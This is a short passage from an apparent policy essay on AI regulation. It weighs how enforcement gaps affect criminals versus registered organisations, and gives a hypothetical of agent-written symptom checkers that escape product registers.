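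These gaps would defeat a scheme meant to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, who would use them. That task belongs mainly to the controls on developers. The gaps would do much less damage to a scheme meant to ensure that clinics, employers and lenders use checked products, because these organisations have known addresses, sign contracts and can lose customers or licences.

The limit could become more serious if people have agents write their software instead of buying it. Suppose 100,000 patients each ask the same agent for a symptom checker, and 1% of the programs overlook signs of a stroke. A thousand people would then rely on faulty medical software that appears in no register. Officials could not trace the individual programs, but the agent's developer might be able to correct the agent so that it doesn't repeat the mistake in new programs.
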